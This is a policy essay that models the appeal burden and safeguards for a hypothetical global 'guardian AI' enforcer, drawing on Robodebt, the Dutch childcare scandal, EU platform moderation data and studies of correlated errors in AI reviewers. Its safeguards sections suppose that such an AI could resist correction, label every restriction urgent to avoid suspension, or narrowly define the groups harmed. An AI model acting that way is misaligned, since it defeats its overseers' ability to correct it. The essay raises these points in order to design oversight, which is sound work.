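Suppose a guardian AI imposes 8 billion restrictions a year, about one for every person alive, ranging from a blocked purchase to an arrest. Only 0.1% of them are wrong. Of the people it restricts wrongly, 10% appeal, as do 1% of the people it restricts correctly. The appeal formula then gives these results.

| | Wrongful | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
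| Restrictions | 8 million | 7,992 million | 8,000 million |
| Appeals | 0.8 million | 79.9 million | about 81 million |
| Restrictions nobody appeals | 7.2 million | 7,912 million | about 7,919 million |

Only about 1% of the appeals deserve to succeed. If each appeal takes ten hours to review and a reviewer works 1,600 hours a year, reviewing them all would take about 500,000 full-time reviewers a year. At US$50,000 each, they would cost US$25 billion a year, around 2% of the price of Bostrom's surveillance system, so a world that could afford the system could afford them too.

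Keeping the reviewers attentive would be harder. Each would decide 160 appeals a year, of which fewer than two would be justified. They would learn to expect appeals to fail, and a reviewer who rejected every appeal unread would be right 99% of the time. Leniency would also be risky. If reviewers mistakenly lifted 1% of the correct restrictions they reviewed, they would free about 800,000 people who should have stayed restricted, as many as had a justified appeal. Wrongly cancelling a Robodebt demand would have cost the Australian government about A$4,100 on average, but one of Bostrom's plotters could destroy a city if released by mistake.

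Greater accuracy would barely reduce the reviewers' workload. If only 0.01% of restrictions were wrong, reviewers would still receive about 80 million appeals, of which one in a thousand would be justified. The workload depends mainly on how many people appeal against correct restrictions. If 0.1% of correctly restricted people appealed instead of 1%, there would be about 9 million appeals, enough work for 55,000 reviewers, and 9% would be justified.

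### Online platforms as a test case

Large online platforms already enforce rules across borders, often automatically. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms in the European Union must give users a reason for each restriction and let them complain internally. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body. In August 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* contained 3.71 billion statements of reasons from the previous 180 days. They came from 365 platforms, and 42% concerned fully automated decisions. At that rate, the EU alone would produce about 7.5 billion a year, so 8 billion restrictions worldwide is plausible. However, many of these decisions concern products for sale and are trivial compared with an arrest.

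Internal complaints often succeed. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users had challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which tabulates the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, counts 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome and a reversal rate of 39%. These figures exclude the 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which disclosed no outcomes.

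This is far above the 1% in the worldwide calculation, probably because platforms make many more mistakes than the imaginary guardian. TikTok received 15.4 million complaints and reversed its decision in 46% of them, or about 7.1 million. In the same half-year, it took between 169 million and 259 million moderation actions on its own initiative. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the EU database, which gives the lower number, with TikTok's own report, which gives the higher one. Complaints therefore amounted to roughly 6% to 9% of actions, and reversals to 3% to 4%. These shares are approximate because some complaints concern other decisions, such as a refusal to remove a post.

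Trujillo and colleagues also show why an enforcer's own accuracy figures are a poor guide. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of user content was 98.9% accurate but caught only 0.15% of violations. If violations are rare, a system that flags almost nothing will be right nearly every time, like the reviewer who rejects every appeal. YouTube also reported about 30 million own-initiative actions against user content for the half-year, while the public database contained about 170,000.

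Very few users take their case to an outside body. The largest platforms reported 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints. Of the 7,770 that were decided, 85.5% went against the platform, but this figure does not measure how often platforms were wrong, because users can win by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers 10,285 decisions made by one certified body from April 2025 to March 2026. In 72% of them, the user won by default because the platform had not supplied the content. Where reviewers saw the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Users won 88% of all the body's decisions, which suggests that the 85.5% also consists largely of defaults.

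A user who wins by default may gain little, because the decision does not bind the platform and Appeals Centre Europe often does not learn whether the platform carried it out. Users sent it more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts, but platforms supplied enough material for it to review fewer than 150. It depended on the platforms for evidence, as the Australian Ombudsman and the Dutch courts had depended on the agencies whose decisions they reviewed.

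Another 39% of eligible disputes came from people who wanted a platform to remove content it had left up. A guardian AI would face the same kind of complaint from people who thought it had failed to protect them. The worldwide calculation leaves out these appeals, so the total could be higher.

Human review can also shrink while mass enforcement continues. TikTok cut its EU moderators from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026), an article in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks. It removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, nearly 28,000 for each remaining moderator. A moderator who reviewed nothing else would have had only about two minutes for each removal.

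### What would probably go wrong

A guardian's errors would tend to affect the same kind of person everywhere. If it misread an ordinary laboratory purchase as preparation for an attack, it would restrict researchers in every country on the same day. Robodebt's income averaging and the Dutch all-or-nothing rule each had this effect within one country. The error rate of 0.1% would then be an average of very good and very bad years. Outsiders would also have less to compare the guardian with. Critics could compare Robodebt with the older manual procedure, and the Dutch rule with income tax. Bostrom warns that a world government might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way.

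Most of the people wronged would probably never appeal. The calculation assumes that 10% would, but at most about 2% of Australians with an averaged debt went to the tribunal. TikTok's users complain more readily, but they do it through an online form, which is much easier than finding five-year-old payslips. An appeal against a guardian could be harder than either, because the guardian would restrict some people for what it expected them to do. Someone wrongly suspected of planning an attack would have no document, like a payslip, to prove that she wasn't. The guardian might also have to keep its reasons secret, since explaining why a combination of purchases is dangerous could teach others how to make a weapon. Dutch parents faced a similar problem because the agency hid its risk profiles.

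Measures against frivolous appeals could discourage more people from appealing. Platforms may suspend users who repeatedly make unfounded complaints, and YouTube reported about 1.5 million such suspensions in half a year. Some limit is reasonable when one person can send thousands of complaints. But if 99% of appeals fail, as in the worldwide calculation, a rule that penalises failure will also deter people with a good case.

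Successful appeals might leave the guardian's rules unchanged. Centrelink could keep averaging incomes because conceding each tribunal case cost it little. A guardian would have a similar reason to concede single cases, since releasing one person carries a small risk, while changing the rule could let an attack through. Goertzel would make some changes harder still by giving his AI nanny a strong inhibition against modifying its goals. This prediction is less certain than the others because designers could require the guardian to apply each ruling to everyone in the same position. They would then have to guard against the Dutch failure, in which one mistaken reading of the law bound everyone for eight years.

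Redress would also be slower than enforcement. At 8 million wrongful restrictions a year, the guardian would impose about 22,000 a day. That adds up to 1.4 million in the 65 days that Appeals Centre Europe needs on average for a decision, and 21 million in the 32 months between Carney's first known tribunal ruling and the end of averaging. A guardian could lift restrictions quickly once someone had established the error, but compensating people would require finding out what each had lost, and some losses would be irreversible if the guardian had used force. The Dutch recovery operation is still assessing losses seven years after the court dropped the all-or-nothing rule.

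### Who could stop a global enforcer

Pressure from outside the agencies ended both national schemes, through two lawsuits in Australia and growing public criticism in the Netherlands. The litigants and critics did not have to accept how the agencies interpreted their own rules, and they could speak publicly without the agencies' permission. Both governments had to obey courts and answer to parliaments.

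The European Commission and national regulators can also take action against the platforms. A guardian strong enough to enforce rules on every state might have no outside power above it. Goertzel's 200-year limit would give it an end date, but no one could use the limit to correct a bad rule in its third year.

Bostrom's "structured transparency" is a better candidate. Several independent parties would each have to give permission before a surveillance system could operate, so any one of them could stop it by refusing. This would be a real check, but it could only stop the whole system. If the system was preventing mass murder, few would switch it off over a small percentage of wrongful restrictions. A power to suspend one rule while the rest stayed in force would be easier to use. The parties would also have to be independent, which is doubtful if a single superpower imposed the system on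 everyone else. Bostrom accepts that a system imposed this way could meet the needs of his argument.

Outside critics would need information too. In the High-tech Panopticon, the authorities could watch everything people typed or had on their screens. An official would struggle to contact a journalist unnoticed, as the Centrelink worker did in 2017, and a wrongly restricted person would struggle to speak to a lawyer in private.

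### Objections to the comparison

A guardian AI might make far fewer mistakes than the two national agencies. Robodebt's main fault was elementary, and a very capable AI with current information would probably avoid it. But it could still apply a bad rule perfectly, as the Dutch agency often did. Someone other than the guardian would also have to measure its accuracy, because a self-reported score can mean very little, as YouTube's figures show.

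Another objection is that a guardian with a narrow mandate would act rarely. If it imposed 8 million restrictions a year instead of 8 billion, at the same rates of error and appeal, people would file about 81,000 appeals, which 500 reviewers could handle. The prediction of an enormous workload would then be wrong.

But a guardian that seldom errs about any one person can still be wrong about most of those it restricts when the people it is looking for are very rare. Suppose that 8,000 people, one in a million, are planning mass murder. The guardian finds all of them but also wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It then restricts 8 million innocent people, a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Even that ratio would require the guardian to wrongly flag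 no more than one innocent person in 10,000. About 99% of the people it restricted would deserve release, the reverse of the worldwide calculation, and reviewers would have to pick out the 1% who did not. Anyone who promises an error rate of 0.1% should therefore say whether it is a share of the restrictions or of all innocent people.

A guardian might also correct itself. There is some support for this from the platforms, which reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, far more than any court could have heard. Once a guardian recognised a faulty rule, it could probably undo every use of that rule within a day, while the Dutch authorities have spent years going through files. The difficulty is recognising the fault, which Centrelink's first reassessment of Ms D's debt failed to do. The guardian could supply its own reviewers to do the 800 million hours of work in the worldwide calculation,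 but they might miss the same faults it does.

The strongest objection is that the national failures owed much to politics, since Australian ministers wanted savings and the Dutch government was campaigning against fraud. Goertzel argues that power tends to corrupt because of human psychology, which an AI built to pursue fixed goals need not share. If he is right, a guardian AI would have no career to protect and no reason to mislead an ombudsman. The Australian case would then be a much weaker guide, because concealment helped keep that scheme going.

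The Dutch judges gained nothing from the reclaims, yet they kept upholding the rule, partly for consistency. An AI that valued consistency as highly could make the same mistake without any bad motive. People would also have to build the guardian and decide on its mandate. Goertzel takes seriously the fear that its developers might secretly program it to obey only them, and he recommends an open, international and democratic process to make this less likely. Even if the developers did no such thing, the governments that had installed the guardian would have political reasons to defend it when the first complaints arrived.

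## Safeguards tested against the two cases

Robodebt officials withheld legal advice from the Ombudsman, so a safeguard that relied on their goodwill would have achieved little. Six other safeguards could limit an enforcer, or expose its mistakes, even if it resisted correction. Australia and the Netherlands have adopted parts of some of them. In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the Australian government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, some only in principle. It also agreed with the Commissioner that the recommendations alone could not prevent another Robodebt, because so much depends on the will of the government of the day.

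### Limiting enforcement to what reviewers can handle

Under a cap, an agency may impose only as many sanctions as its reviewers could check. The cap has to assume that everyone who might have a good case will appeal, because a low appeal rate makes almost any number of sanctions look manageable. In the earlier invented example, reviewers who could handle a million sanctions a year at a 2.5% appeal rate could handle only 62,500 if every wrongly sanctioned person appealed.

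AAT1 received about 13,000 welfare cases in its busiest recent year. If two-thirds of averaged debts were wrong and the tribunal had heard nothing else, a cap based on that caseload would have allowed about 19,500 debts a year. That is roughly a year's work under the old manual procedure, but only a week's letters under Robodebt. A cap would have kept the scheme small, but its debts would still have been unlawful. It would have helped Dutch parents less, because the highest court had the capacity to hear their cases and still upheld the rule.

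A cap lets some people keep money they owe, which is one reason governments tend to let cases come in faster than reviewers can decide them. According to *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, the US office that hears Medicare appeals decided 79,377 cases in 2013 and received 384,151 new ones. Judges in the much larger disability benefits system were deciding more than two cases each per working day.

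The Dutch government responded to the backlog in its recovery operation by proposing longer deadlines, with up to 30 months for objections instead of 18 weeks. In its advice on the bill, Raad van State (2024) called the longer deadlines understandable but legally vulnerable, and pointed out that they would not speed anything up. The operation's staff had grown fivefold in three years, from 420 to more than 2,100 full-time posts, while the number of possible victims had grown more than sevenfold.

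A cap is practical at a guardian AI's scale as long as the AI is accurate. In the worldwide calculation, the 81 million yearly appeals would rise only to about 88 million if every wrongly restricted person appealed. But if a faulty rule made half of the 8 billion restrictions wrong, about 4 billion appeals would be justified. Reviewing them at ten hours each would take 25 million reviewers.

A strict cap would rightly stop the guardian in such a year, but it would also let attackers switch off protection by filing appeals in bulk. Counting people instead of appeals would make this harder, and so would pausing the least urgent kinds of enforcement first. The guardian would still need an exemption for emergencies, and someone other than the guardian would have to decide what counts as one.

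### Suspending a sanction on appeal

If an appeal suspends a sanction, the agency bears the cost of delay and has a reason to want a quick decision. For a debt, that cost is small. At 4% interest, waiting 16 weeks to collect an average Robodebt debt of A$4,100 would have cost the government about A$50.

The Royal Commission's recommendation against collecting disputed debts would have spared appellants the calls and deductions that wore some of them down. It would not have helped the great majority who never appealed, unless it had persuaded more of them to do so.

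Suspension could have hurt some Dutch parents. A family that kept receiving an €8,000 yearly allowance during a two-year appeal could have paid for childcare. But if the court then upheld the all-or-nothing rule, the family might have owed another €16,000. Suspension protects people only if the reviewer reaches the right answer, or if the agency cannot reclaim what it paid in the meantime.

Whether to suspend depends on the harm a mistake would do in either direction. Let *e* be the chance that an appellant's sanction is wrong, *W* the harm of keeping a wrong sanction in place during the appeal, and *R* the harm of lifting a correct one. Suspension is the better policy if

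*eW* > (1 − *e*)*R*

Perhaps two-thirds of averaged debts were wrong (*e*), so suspending collection made sense unless pausing a correct debt did more than twice the harm (*R*) of collecting a wrong one (*W*), which it clearly did not. In the worldwide calculation, only 1% of appeals are justified, so *W* would have to be 99 times as large as *R* for suspension to make sense.

The inequality fails by a wide margin for dangerous restrictions. Suspending the restriction during every appeal would release people from about 80 million correct restrictions a year. If one in a million of those suspensions led to an attack, there would be 80 attacks a year. Automatic suspension would also attract appeals from people who only wanted to delay the restriction.

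A guardian's restrictions could be sorted by these harms, so that an appeal would immediately unfreeze a bank account but would not release a shipment of dangerous pathogens. People whose restrictions could not safely be lifted would need a hearing within days and, if they won, payment for the time they lost. Someone other than the guardian should do the sorting, since the guardian could avoid suspending any restriction by classing them all as urgent.

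### Giving rulings general effect and publishing them

An agency that loses a case could have a fixed time either to appeal or to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. Under such a rule, the Australian department could not have kept conceding one debt at a time. Carney first rejected averaging in March 2017. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet counts about 220,000 reviews under the scheme before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards, so roughly four-fifths of them were still to come. A binding ruling at that point could have prevented most of the wrongful debts.

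The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the AAT in October 2024, has some of the necessary powers. Its president can send a case to a guidance and appeals panel if the case raises an issue of significance to administrative decision-making, and other members must take the panel's guidance decisions into account. The tribunal must publish decisions that reach a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for government policy or administration. The president is also responsible for telling ministers about systemic problems that emerge from the tribunal's cases.

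With these powers, a president who noticed the disagreement over averaging in 2017 could have had a panel rule on it publicly, even though the department did not want to appeal. But the ruling would have decided only one debt. The department could legally have kept averaging until a court stopped it, though it would have had to justify the practice much more fully.

The same reform restored the Administrative Review Council, which can study faults common to many decisions, though it still lacks figures on internal reviews. Robodebt began with a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging, but the government rejected the Commissioner's suggestion to repeal the exemption that protects Cabinet documents from freedom of information requests.

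More welfare appeals succeeded after the rulings on income apportionment, which is some evidence that rulings on a common fault can affect other cases. But Services Australia had already stopped using that method and had little left to defend.

Dutch parents needed a way to correct the general rule. General effect would not have protected them, since it was what made the highest court's mistake so damaging. Proportionality review can correct such a rule, and the court has extended it since the scandal. In a 2022 ruling on the closure of a house in Harderwijk where police had found drugs, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division said judges should ask whether a measure is suitable, whether it is necessary, and whether its burden on the person is reasonable. The last question alone would probably have decided the case of the father with the missing €296 in his favour.

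This kind of review takes time. The Rotterdam judge A.C. Rop considers the change necessary, according to the summary of his article by van der Heijden and Heinrich (2025) in *Kroniek van het algemeen bestuursrecht*, but he warns that very detailed demands from judges could make it almost impossible for authorities to govern and could lengthen the courts' own queues. The Council for the Judiciary raised the same concern about time in its advice on a draft bill to strengthen citizens' protection under general administrative law. Rop would still prefer judges to look for every injustice, as long as they acknowledge the drawbacks.

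A guardian could apply a ruling worldwide within a day, so a mistaken ruling would do immense harm. Each general ruling should therefore expire unless a panel with different members renews it after hearing from people the ruling has hurt. The drawback is that people could not be sure today's rule would last. Publishing the reasons for a restriction might also teach someone how to evade it or how to build a weapon. A court could publish the legal principle and show the technical details only to lawyers with security clearance, but outsiders would then be less able to spot a mistake in those details.

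### Rules on automated decisions

People can hardly challenge a rule they don't know about. Australia promised in 2023 to create a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and consulted on it from November 2024. A narrower duty under amendments to the Privacy Act takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations, including federal agencies, will have to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions that software makes, or substantially helps to make, with personal information when those decisions could significantly affect someone. In 2016 such a notice would have revealed that software was raising debts, but it would not have given recipients the fortnightly calculation they needed.

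The Dutch government has also consulted on algorithmic decisions. In July 2025 a state secretary reported to parliament that respondents had called for concrete transparency rules in the general administrative law act. Van der Heijden and Heinrich add that courts may need expert help to assess such decisions, possibly from a specialised investigating judge. A transparency rule would have mattered to parents who did not know that the tax authority had given them a risk score, but less for the all-or-nothing rule, which was already visible in the published judgments.

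### Auditing random samples

Sampling can find errors even when nobody complains. An auditor draws decisions at random, collects fresh evidence about each and works out how many are wrong. If she finds no errors in 300 files, she can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, she needs 3,000 files without errors. These sample sizes are enough whether the agency made a million decisions or 8 billion.

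Auditing a sample of 500 files would have been enough to expose Robodebt, but an auditor of the Dutch scheme would also have had to question the all-or-nothing rule itself.

An experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over benefits for former soldiers, is a warning about who should check decisions. For nearly 15 years, the Board gave a random 5% to 10% of its draft decisions to a team of full-time lawyers. When the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the decision before issuing it.

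The random selection allowed researchers to compare reviewed cases with similar ones that nobody had reviewed. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) examined nearly 600,000 cases and found that the reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the higher court reversed the board. A companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020), concludes that the board used the programme to reassure Congress and other overseers with an appearance of accuracy.

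The board counted errors very leniently, which let it report accuracy of 91% to 95%. Yet when veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error, the court sent nearly three-quarters of them back, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019). This suggests that the board's reviewers were using a much weaker test than the court, although the figure can't be applied to all decisions because veterans with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal. One of the researchers, David Ames, had led the review team and came to suspect that its work was not benefiting veterans.

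The experiment tested whether a second look improves the individual decisions in the sample. It did not test whether sampling can find a fault common to many files and lead to a change in the rule, which is the use that would have mattered most for Robodebt. Nor does it show that sampling fails when the auditor is independent. Ames and colleagues recommend combining internal management with outside intervention and oversight by the people affected. Ho and Marcus, in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, want agencies to disclose enough for judges, policymakers and the public to verify their quality reviews. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) extend the argument to civil courts, where many people have no lawyer. They contend that due process must cover how an institution secures accuracy across all its cases, because a right to be heard mainly helps those able to use it.

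Sampling takes the least work of the six safeguards at a guardian's scale. At ten hours per file, 19 full-time auditors could check 3,000 restrictions a year. But a sample of that size could easily miss an error that affected one small group. If 100,000 of the 8 billion restrictions fell on laboratory researchers, the chance that the sample included none of them would be about 96%. To catch such errors, auditors would have to sample each rule in each country separately. Checking 3,000 files for each of 10,000 such combinations would mean 30 million files a year, which would take nearly 190,000 people.

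Auditors also need a way to check whether decisions were correct. They could compare an Australian's reported earnings with payroll records, but no record shows whether a man the guardian detained would otherwise have attacked a city. For minor restrictions, such as removing an online post, the guardian could leave a small random share of suspected violations alone so that auditors could see what followed. No one would accept that experiment with suspected mass murderers. In those cases, auditors could check whether the evidence was genuine and whether people with similar evidence against them were treated similarly, but they could not measure how often the predictions were right.

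### Correcting whole groups at once

When one faulty rule has produced many decisions, the agency can undo them together. *Technological Due Process* explains that this suits automated systems because they combine individual decisions with rulemaking, which administrative law used to keep separate. A hearing about one person's debt is poorly suited to correcting what is in effect a rule for hundreds of thousands of people.

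Australia eventually refunded the averaged debts in bulk, and the department could have searched for them as easily in 2017 as in 2020. In the Netherlands, correcting decisions in bulk would have dealt with only part of the harm.

The Dutch agency could still have grouped more of the work. The Raad van State asked whether the agency had considered sorting objections by type instead of handling them in order of arrival, and whether it could issue fewer separate decisions per family. At the end of 2023 the agency had 7,103 open objections, and parents had filed 5,557 appeals over late decisions that year. Handling cases in order of arrival also carried a legal risk, because the European Court of Human Rights accepts a heavy workload as an excuse for delay only if the backlog is temporary and the authorities act at once, for example by putting urgent cases first.

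The Council's later guidance on voluntary compensation, which van der Heijden and Heinrich describe, reflects the same experience. It recommends compensating a clearly defined group, preferably with a limited fixed payment, through an organisation equipped for the task.

Correcting decisions for a whole group means accepting some errors in people's favour. Refunding a debt to someone who really was overpaid costs a few thousand dollars. Lifting restrictions on a whole group is far more dangerous when the rule has caught plotters as well as innocent people. In the earlier example, with a thousand innocent people for every plotter, cancelling every restriction would also free all 8,000 plotters.

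The guardian could instead move the whole group to a lighter restriction, such as a ban on buying certain materials, while reviewers looked at individual cases. Even for this, it would need to record the rule and data that led to each restriction, which software can do easily. Someone independent would also have to define the group, because an enforcer that wants to limit the damage can define it narrowly.

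### Reviewing appeals by machine

An AI reviewer could read each appeal in minutes, which would make suspension less necessary and end the shortage of reviewers. If each machine review cost US$1, the 81 million appeals in the worldwide calculation would cost US$81 million a year instead of US$25 billion. For US$8 billion, a machine could check all 8 billion restrictions without waiting for anyone to appeal, so the low appeal rate would matter much less.

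Tests on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, show some of the consistency this would require. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, whereas sympathy had somewhat influenced the judges. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that in a later experiment, on which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute, human judges disagreed and sometimes made errors, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

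Posner suggests that this strictness may be a weakness, because law students decide in much the same way and few people would want them as judges. The Dutch case supports his view. From 2012, a machine that followed precedent without regard to sympathy would probably have kept upholding reclaims, as the judges did. In Robodebt, a model asked to check the department's sums would have confirmed most of them, but it might well have rejected the debts if asked, as Carney asked, what evidence there was for each fortnight.

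Other tests found less consistency. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals on which real judges had split. Four AI models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges. If advocate quality made no difference, each advocate would win half the time. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won an average of 58% to 71% of the time, and the strongest beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of cases.

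Some of this effect is healthy, because a judge should respond to a better argument and these were hard cases without an agreed right answer. But someone restricted by a guardian would face an opponent with far better means of arguing. Choosing the model that is hardest to persuade would not solve this, since Suttle and Lillis found signs that some models seem steady only because they cannot tell strong arguments from weak ones.

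The record on legal skill and bias is mixed too. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on the exam for Poland's public procurement appeal board. The models did well enough on the knowledge test, but all failed the practical written part. Models that marked the answers often disagreed with the official examiners. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports that models were less swayed by prestige than people were but more inclined to see a victim as virtuous, and that results varied between models and from run to run. Developers have since released stronger models, so these failures may not last, but greater skill will not necessarily solve the problem of shared mistakes.

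### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would have matched one time in three. On another set, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

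Their study also shows that a model grading another model marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrates stronger models because it marks their correct answers as wrong whenever it is wrong itself. A reviewer less capable than the guardian would therefore miss the errors they shared and overturn some correct decisions.

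Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with an expected 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of those people may have been poorly suited to the job. Even so, a person rejected by one model may gain little from appealing to another.

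The calculation below applies this to the 800,000 justified appeals a year in the worldwide example. It assumes that each reviewer mistakenly upholds 5% of the wrongful restrictions it sees and, in the second row, that half of the guardian's errors come from a blind spot every reviewer shares. Both figures are assumptions because the 60% figure measures which wrong answer models choose, not how often they are wrong together. With three reviewers, any one of them can lift a restriction.

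| Justified appeals that fail | One reviewer | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 40,000 | 100 |
| Half of the guardian's errors shared | 420,000 | about 400,000 |

Adding reviewers almost eliminates errors if those errors are independent, but barely helps if the reviewers share a blind spot. If each reviewer also mistakenly lifts 1% of correct restrictions, three reviewers would wrongly lift about 2.4 million a year, compared with 0.8 million for one.

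### What independence would require

A reviewing model from a different company would still need different training data and a different design, and it should form its view before seeing the guardian's conclusion. It would also need evidence from another source. In Ms D's case under Robodebt, reasoning about the tax record could not have replaced her payslips. The person appealing should have an AI advocate as good as the guardian's, because the advocate's quality strongly affected the outcome in the tests.

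Designers could measure the reviewer's independence from the guardian instead of assuming it. Auditors could plant test cases with known answers among the appeals, including copies of the guardian's past mistakes, and count how many the reviewer caught. Kim and colleagues recommend a similar check of each pair of models against correct answers. The method works only for errors people already know how to recognise, so a blind spot shared by the guardian, the reviewer and the auditors would stay hidden.

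Human judges could supply a different perspective, but they increasingly use the same tools. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) shows that 22.4% of US federal judges surveyed used AI at least weekly. Their most common professional use was legal research, where a model can shape a judge's view of a case before she has formed her own. A guardian's designers could reserve a random share of appeals for people working without AI and compare their decisions with the machine's. At ten hours per appeal, ten thousand appeals a year would occupy only about 63 reviewers. When the two disagreed, a further inquiry would have to find out who was right, because the people might have made the mistake.
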